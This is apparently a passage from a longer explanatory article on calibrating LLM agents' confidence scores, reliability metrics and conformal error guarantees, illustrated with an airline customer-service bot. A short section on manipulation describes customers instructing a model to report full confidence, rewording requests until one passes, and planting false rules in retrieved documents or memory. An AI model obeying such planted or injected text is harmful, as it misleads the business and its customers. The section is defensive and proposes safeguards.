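For GPT-5.2-Codex, the change was almost the same for solutions that passed (11 points) and those that failed (12 points). Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but AUROC didn't improve. Platt scaling, which corrects confidence scores with a formula fitted to graded results, reduced the ordinary reviews' calibration error to 0.01 without bug hunting, but stating 35% for every solution would also have given an error near zero. If the researchers fitted the formula to the same 100 tasks they scored it on, 0.01 also understates the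 error to expect on new tasks.

Bug hunting may have helped the other two models tell failures from successes. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18). Bug hunting more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. The airline could test whether it is worth the extra cost by running both kinds of review on a few hundred graded jobs and comparing their AUROCs.

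Reviewing another model's work didn't remove the overconfidence. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Agreement between models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the work started, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

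Rabanser and colleagues also asked for a confidence estimate after the task, but from the agent that had done it, and their results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best-calibrated models on GAIA, whereas it was overconfident by 34 points in Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews. GAIA questions have short factual answers, while Kaddour and colleagues' repair tasks were hard enough that Claude failed nearly three-quarters of them. Good calibration on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

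The results for discrimination are less clear. Rabanser and colleagues write that it has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench, the customer-service test. But in the captions of their detailed plots, they describe most models' confidence on this test as no better than random for choosing which results to trust, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. An airline would therefore need to test the improvement before relying on it.

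### Four parts of an agent's reliability

A firm needs to know more about an agent than its confidence score. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability covers the calibration and discrimination discussed so far, and they summarise it with the Brier score.

Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. For outcomes, the researchers calculate

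consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A customer-service agent with a low score might approve a refund for one passenger and refuse it to another in the same position.

Outcome consistency was low across the 15 models, and newer ones didn't reliably do better. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The amount of compute they used for the same task also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One possible reason is that larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another is that the formula gives a perfect consistency score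 to a model that fails every time.

Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. If rewording the requests lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9. Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but some were sensitive to paraphrases with the typos and abbreviations that real customers use. The tool-failure test was mild, however. The researchers set tool calls to fail 20% of the time, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with rising odds of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

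The safety measure combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violation is. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of their overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, but charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation for every model. A language model judged these violations, so the counts include its mistakes.

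The overall score averages the other three parts. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

### What faulty answer keys change

Removing the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench left 26 tasks and raised every model's accuracy. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every model, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

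A faulty answer key makes an agent look overconfident without necessarily making it look inconsistent. If an agent solves a task in every run but the key is wrong, every run counts as a failure, and the consistency score for that task stays at 1. An airline with a doubtful answer key can still learn something from repeated runs, even though its calibration figures may be badly wrong.

The smaller set also makes estimates of the success rate less precise. With only 26 tasks, a measured success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15 percentage points on either side.

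### Whether better models make this unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would not need a separate measure of reliability, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. They still defend measuring reliability separately because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. When accuracy is below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in reliability as much as the consistent and erratic models described earlier.

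The objection is stronger for consistency than the reply suggests. By the paper's formula, an agent that succeeds in half of its runs can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds in 90% can't score below 0.64, and at 99% the minimum is 0.96. Higher accuracy therefore raises this score even if nobody works on consistency. It doesn't set a similar minimum for discrimination. An agent that completes 99% of refunds correctly may give the remaining 1% the same confidence as the rest, and the airline would have no way to pick them out.

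## Setting a threshold, and what happens when conditions change

Before a confidence score can change what the airline does, the airline has to choose an action for each value. Suppose an employee's time costs $2 to check a drafted reply and $5 to write one from scratch, and a wrong reply costs the airline $50. If a draft has probability p of being right, the choices have these average costs in dollars:

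- Sending it unchecked costs 50(1 − p).
- Having an employee check it, and rewrite it if it is wrong, costs 2 + 5(1 − p).
- Discarding it and having an employee write the reply costs 5.

Sending is cheapest when p is above about 96%, checking is cheapest between 40% and 96%, and discarding is cheapest below 40%. This assumes that employees catch every error in the drafts they check. If they miss some, checking is worth less, so the middle range shrinks.

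These cut-offs apply to true probabilities, so the airline has to correct an overconfident score first or find a threshold by counting errors.

### Recalibrating the score

Temperature scaling corrects a confidence score c by dividing its log-odds by a number T:

ln(c′/(1 − c′)) = (1/T) × ln(c/(1 − c))

Developers choose the T that makes the new scores c′ fit a set of graded answers best. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, which reduces overconfidence. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, so it can also shift all the scores up or down:

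ln(c′/(1 − c′)) = a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the model gave confidences of 95%, 80% and 50% to groups that were right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the confidences to 81%, 67% and 50%. No value of T can correct the last group, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. Platt scaling with a = 0.63 and b = −0.45 gives 80%, 60% and 39%, which almost exactly match the actual accuracies.

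As long as T and a are positive, neither formula changes the ranking, because a higher score before the correction is still higher afterwards. However, when developers apply temperature scaling to all the options of a multiple-choice question at once, the ranking of questions by confidence can change slightly, although the model's chosen option for each question stays the same.

*Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) shows that recalibration can do little to help a confidence score that ranks predictions badly. The study asked two open models to predict whether a speaker's emotional state was about to change, and to state their confidence. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of the larger model, Qwen3 14B, by 65% on one set of dialogues and 29% on another. But dropping its least confident predictions made its results worse in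 all six comparisons, while doing the same for Mistral 7B improved results in all six.

### Testing a threshold

The airline can also test a threshold directly on held-out answers, which are graded answers it did not use to build or tune the score. Suppose 300 held-out answers score above the threshold and 6 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is just under 4%, because if the true rate were 4%, a sample of 300 would contain 6 or fewer errors slightly less than 5% of the time. The rule of three is the same calculation for a sample with no errors.

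This bound is invalid if the airline chose the threshold on the same 300 answers, as it is for the best of 20 models. The airline can instead choose the threshold on one set of graded answers and calculate the bound on another. If it has only one set, it can list its thresholds in advance, test them from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. The last threshold that passed is valid.

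In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on 1,172 school science questions. They used half the questions to pick, from 100 candidates, the loosest threshold whose 95% upper bound on the error rate was at most 10%, then measured the error rate on the other half. Qwen3-4B got 12.6% of the questions wrong when it answered all of them. With the threshold, it answered 85% of them and got an average of 7.0% of those wrong.

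However, the measured error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 random splits, about twice the 5% the method was meant to allow. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set and a loose bound, but a loose bound should make violations rarer. A more likely cause is that they chose among 100 thresholds using the same answers, without correcting for the number of thresholds they tried. Chance variation in the test half also pushes some measured rates above 10% when the true rate is lower.

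Grading mistakes affect the threshold too. When Salem and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the calibration labels, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to 8.5%. With that many labels reversed, even perfect answers would appear to be 10% wrong, so almost no threshold could pass. Random grading mistakes therefore mostly reduce the share of questions answered, whereas a grader who overlooks real errors would let a threshold pass that allows too many errors.

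### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a way to set thresholds with a guarantee that holds however good or bad the confidence score is. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to long answers, which often mix true and false claims. Their method removes doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer. For the airline, it would work like this:

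1. Collect a calibration set of 99 old messages, generate a reply to each, and split the replies into separate claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score and have someone mark it right or wrong.
3. Give each reply a score of its own, equal to the highest confidence of any wrong claim in it. Keeping only claims above that level would have removed all its errors. A reply without errors gets the lowest possible score.
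4. Sort the 99 reply scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of replies, α is the tolerated error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 10%, this is the 90th score, and it becomes the threshold.
5. In each new reply, delete every claim whose confidence isn't above the threshold.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90%, every claim left in a new reply is right. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new message and the 99 old ones were equally likely to come in any order. The new reply's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the threshold removes all the reply's errors.

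That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new messages. With 99 calibration replies, the true rate for the airline's particular threshold could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

Conformal risk control extends the idea from a yes-or-no outcome to any loss between 0 and 1. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that describe images, uses the share of unsupported claims among those kept. The standard method needs a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, or a cautious version of the loss that has this property. It calculates the average loss R(λ) on the calibration set for each threshold λ and picks the loosest one that satisfies

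(n/(n + 1)) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst possible result on the new case. With 99 calibration replies and a limit of 10%, the average loss on those replies can be at most 9.1%, which keeps the expected loss on a new reply at or below 10%. Salem and colleagues use the same name for their method, but theirs guarantees with 95% confidence that the error rate among the answers sent is below the limit.

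### What the guarantee leaves out

Most of these methods count an empty reply as a success because it contains no errors, so a system can meet its target by saying very little. Wen and colleagues applied conformal risk control to small networks trained to forecast emotional changes, and the average loss was within the limit in all 12 of their settings. For one network on dialogues from a television series, the average loss was between 8% and 14%. But the network made only 2% to 4% of its possible predictions, and in the dialogues where it made any, an average of 51% to 57% of them were wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) avoids this problem by setting its limit on the error rate among accepted answers.

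The guarantee also doesn't apply to individual answers or to every group of customers. Suppose 30 of the airline's 300 held-out answers concern bereavement fares, and all six errors are among them. The overall error rate is 2%, but 20% of the bereavement answers are wrong. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended Mohri and Hashimoto's method in 2024 to give guarantees for subgroups of prompts.

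Guaranteeing an error limit for each group of questions usually means the model answers fewer of them. Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, with a correction for testing several groups. The error rate for Qwen3-4B never exceeded 10% in 500 trials, but the model answered only 48% of the questions instead of 85%. Each group also needs its own graded answers. For a 10% limit, at least 29 of them must be above the threshold, and 29 is enough only if all are right.

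### How much text the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. With the filter, the share of outputs with no false claims rose from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics. The filter kept most of the claims.

More recent results show a larger tradeoff. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the filter to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which searched Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The table gives results for a target of 95%.

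| Questions | Claims removed | Replies left empty | Fully supported replies, unfiltered | Fully supported, among non-empty filtered replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several facts needed) | 76% | 64% | 81% | 95% |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 89% | 83% | 65% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 49% | 85% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of the replies met the standard, counting empty ones, which is above the target. But 11% of the non-empty replies had at least one unsupported claim. A 90% target removed 64% of the claims on the same questions, and 15% of the non-empty replies still had an unsupported claim. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, lost a similar share of its claims at the 95% target (61% to 88%).

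The confidence score probably explains much of this loss. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 judge which claims were least certain. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by its similarity to a retrieved passage, multiplied by that passage's similarity to the search query. A claim that customers have 30 days to apply can closely resemble a passage that gives them 90. When false claims score highly, the threshold must be set above their scores, which removes many true claims too.

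The calibration sets were also very small. With 30 replies and a target of 95%, the formula picks the 30th of 30 scores, so the worst reply sets the threshold. For any target above 96.8%, the formula would remove every reply. Each test used 100 different splits of only 60 questions, and each model also judged whether its own claims had support. The exact percentages could therefore change a lot in a larger study, but a firm that calibrates on a few dozen replies should expect a similar problem.

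Deleting claims can also damage an argument. If a reply works out a refund deadline in three steps and the filter deletes the second, the conclusion no longer follows from the remaining steps. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the claims that are kept to be coherent as well as factual.

### When the mix of questions shifts

Exchangeability fails when new messages differ from the calibration set. Suppose that answers with a confidence score of 0.9 are right 95% of the time on baggage and 60% of the time on refunds. If 80% of these answers concern baggage and the rest concern refunds, 88% are right, and the score looks well calibrated. If a wave of cancellations reduces baggage's share to 40%, only 74% are right, even though the model's accuracy on each topic and the confidence score haven't changed.

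Salem and colleagues measured this effect by calibrating on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing on a mix that was half hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. The failures were mostly small, since Qwen's average error rate rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's score instead, error rates still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials across three models. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced the share of failed trials to between 2% and 7%.

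*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested thresholds for models that choose between options, in nine environments that differed from the calibration data. Each method had three runs per environment, and error rates exceeded the 10% limit in 3 to 6 of the 27 runs. The guarantee allows a 10% chance of failure, or about 2.7 expected failures, so some methods were close to that number and others had about twice as many. The paper suggests that a single threshold on the highest probability does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options, because a 60% probability is much stronger evidence for one of ten options than for one of two.

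For claims in longer answers, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that the filter's guarantee was not robust when the calibration claims came from a different source than the test claims. But in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on LongFact, a collection of long factual answers, kept the error on another collection, FactScore, broadly in line with the targets. Both collections test general factual writing, so they may have been similar enough for the thresholds to carry over. The airline would have to grade some of its own messages to know which case applied to them.

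A shift can also make a threshold too strict. When Salem and colleagues applied thresholds from a hard exam with ten options per question to the school science questions, Llama answered 29% of them, compared with 70% under the threshold set on those questions. The other two models answered none. With such a threshold, an airline wouldn't send more wrong answers, but its staff would have to handle messages the model could have answered.

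A decision policy can fail to transfer for the same reasons. Wen and colleagues compared rules for deciding when a system should commit to a forecast of emotion and when it should wait for more of the conversation. On the television dialogues, where emotions changed often, a rule that planned several steps ahead scored 9.3 points higher than a calibrated threshold on a measure that rewards early and correct warnings. On everyday conversations, where emotions rarely changed, it scored 3 to 4 points lower than the threshold. They also trained a policy to switch between two such rules according to how often emotions were changing. They report that this policy did not transfer reliably between the two sets of dialogues and recommend recalibrating it for each, but they give no figure for its performance after transfer. Answering questions about fares is a very different task, but it also requires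 a system to choose when to act on a doubtful prediction.

### When the wording changes

Rewording the prompt can also change a confidence score. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and others that newer models have since replaced. They asked for answers in ten equivalent ways and asked the models to state their confidence in seven, such as with a percentage, a number from 0 to 10, or a phrase like "highly likely". For one of GPT-4o's answers, stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the prompt. With a threshold of 90%, the airline would send or withhold the same answer depending on how it asked for the model's confidence.

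That was an extreme case. Across all the models, stated confidence typically varied by about 10 percentage points between prompts (one standard deviation). The figure was 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 25 for the smallest model, OLMo 2 7B.

Xia and colleagues also checked for the opposite failure, where a score stays the same even though the answer's meaning has changed. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more the confidence differed between groups than within a group.

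| Score | Response to a change in meaning |
|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.229 |
| Token probability | 0.194 |
| Random numbers | 0.091 |
| Separate trained classifier | 0.072 |
| Stated confidence | 0.065 |
| Token probability after Platt scaling | 0.045 |

Stated confidence changed less than random numbers did when the answer changed, which suggests that the models were often rating the question rather than their particular answer. If the airline's model drafted "30 days" instead of "90 days", its stated confidence might barely change. The result for Platt scaling is less worrying than it looks, because the formula squeezed the scores into a narrow range, which shrinks every difference without changing the order. This also makes the scores look steadier when the prompt changes. A small change in confidence isn't always a fault, since two different wrong answers should both get low confidence.

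A new prompt can also change the error rate among answers above a threshold. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt and kept it when they switched to two others. More formal wording made almost no difference. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model got 20.3% of its accepted answers wrong, twice the limit. A new threshold brought this down to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36% of the questions instead of 67%. An airline that added "think step by step" to its prompt to improve its answers could end up with twice the error rate it allows, with no sign of the change in the confidence scores.

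### Silent updates and manipulation

A provider can change a model without changing its name, and the airline may notice only when the results change. The old threshold may stop working even if the new version is more accurate overall, for instance if its confidence scores now cluster near 99%. Updates to the retrieval software, the policy documents or the grader can have the same effect. The airline can ask its provider for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn. It also needs to record which model, prompt and documents produced each reply, so that it doesn't mix results from different systems when calculating an error rate.

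Deliberate manipulation breaks exchangeability in a different way, because the sender chooses the message for its effect on the model. A customer who wants an undeserved refund might tell the model to report full confidence, or keep rewording a request until a favourable reply passes the threshold. Even if only one attempt in 100 produces a wrong reply that passes, a persistent customer may well get one.

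Someone could also tamper with the documents that the model reads. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers steered a system's later actions by planting text in its retrieved documents or stored memory. A false refund rule planted this way, like an outdated deadline, wouldn't make the model's answers disagree with each other, and a claim filter that looks for support in those documents would approve it. The airline can limit who may edit the documents, keep customers from seeing the score, and cap the number of attempts. For costly actions such as large refunds, it should require a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as looking up the fare rules in the booking system.

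### What monitoring can detect

The airline can detect some changes before anyone grades a reply by tracking the mix of topics, the distribution of confidence scores and the share of messages that go to employees. It can also run the same few hundred test messages every day and compare the replies and scores with earlier ones. A sudden difference on these test messages points to a change in the model or its software, while a difference only in live traffic points to a change in what customers ask. In the baggage and refunds example, the topic counts alone would show the shift from 80/20 to 40/60, and the airline could calculate the new accuracy of 74% from the old figures for each topic.

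These signals do not detect changes in the correct answers. If the airline shortens its refund deadline but forgets to update the model's documents, customers ask the same questions and the model gives the same replies with the same confidence. Only someone who compares the replies with the new policy will find the errors.

The airline therefore has to keep grading a random sample of the replies it sends. Suppose the true error rate is 2% and an employee grades 300 replies a month, which gives six errors on average. If 11 or more errors trigger an alarm, there will be a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has about a 65% chance of going off in the first month and an 88% chance within two. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would usually go unnoticed for much longer. The airline should also grade some replies that the system withheld, because otherwise it can't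 tell whether its threshold has become too strict.

Checking the running total every day and reacting to the first bad result would cause many more false alarms. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential change detection, which is designed for repeated checks. They also warn that cases in a live stream depend on one another, as related test questions do. For example, one cancelled flight can produce 50 identical mistakes. The airline can't calculate a failure rate from complaints unless it also records how many replies it sent.

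After an alarm or a known change, the airline can have employees check every draft until it has graded enough new replies to set a new threshold. In Salem and colleagues' experiment with Llama, 25 graded answers from the new set of questions weren't enough to approve any threshold at a 10% error limit. With 50, the model could answer 28% of the questions; with 100, 56%; and with 500, 70%. With a limit of 2% or 4%, the airline would need several times as many graded replies. If only the calibration has drifted, Platt scaling on the new grades will correct the percentages. If the score no longer ranks right replies above wrong ones, the airline needs a different score.
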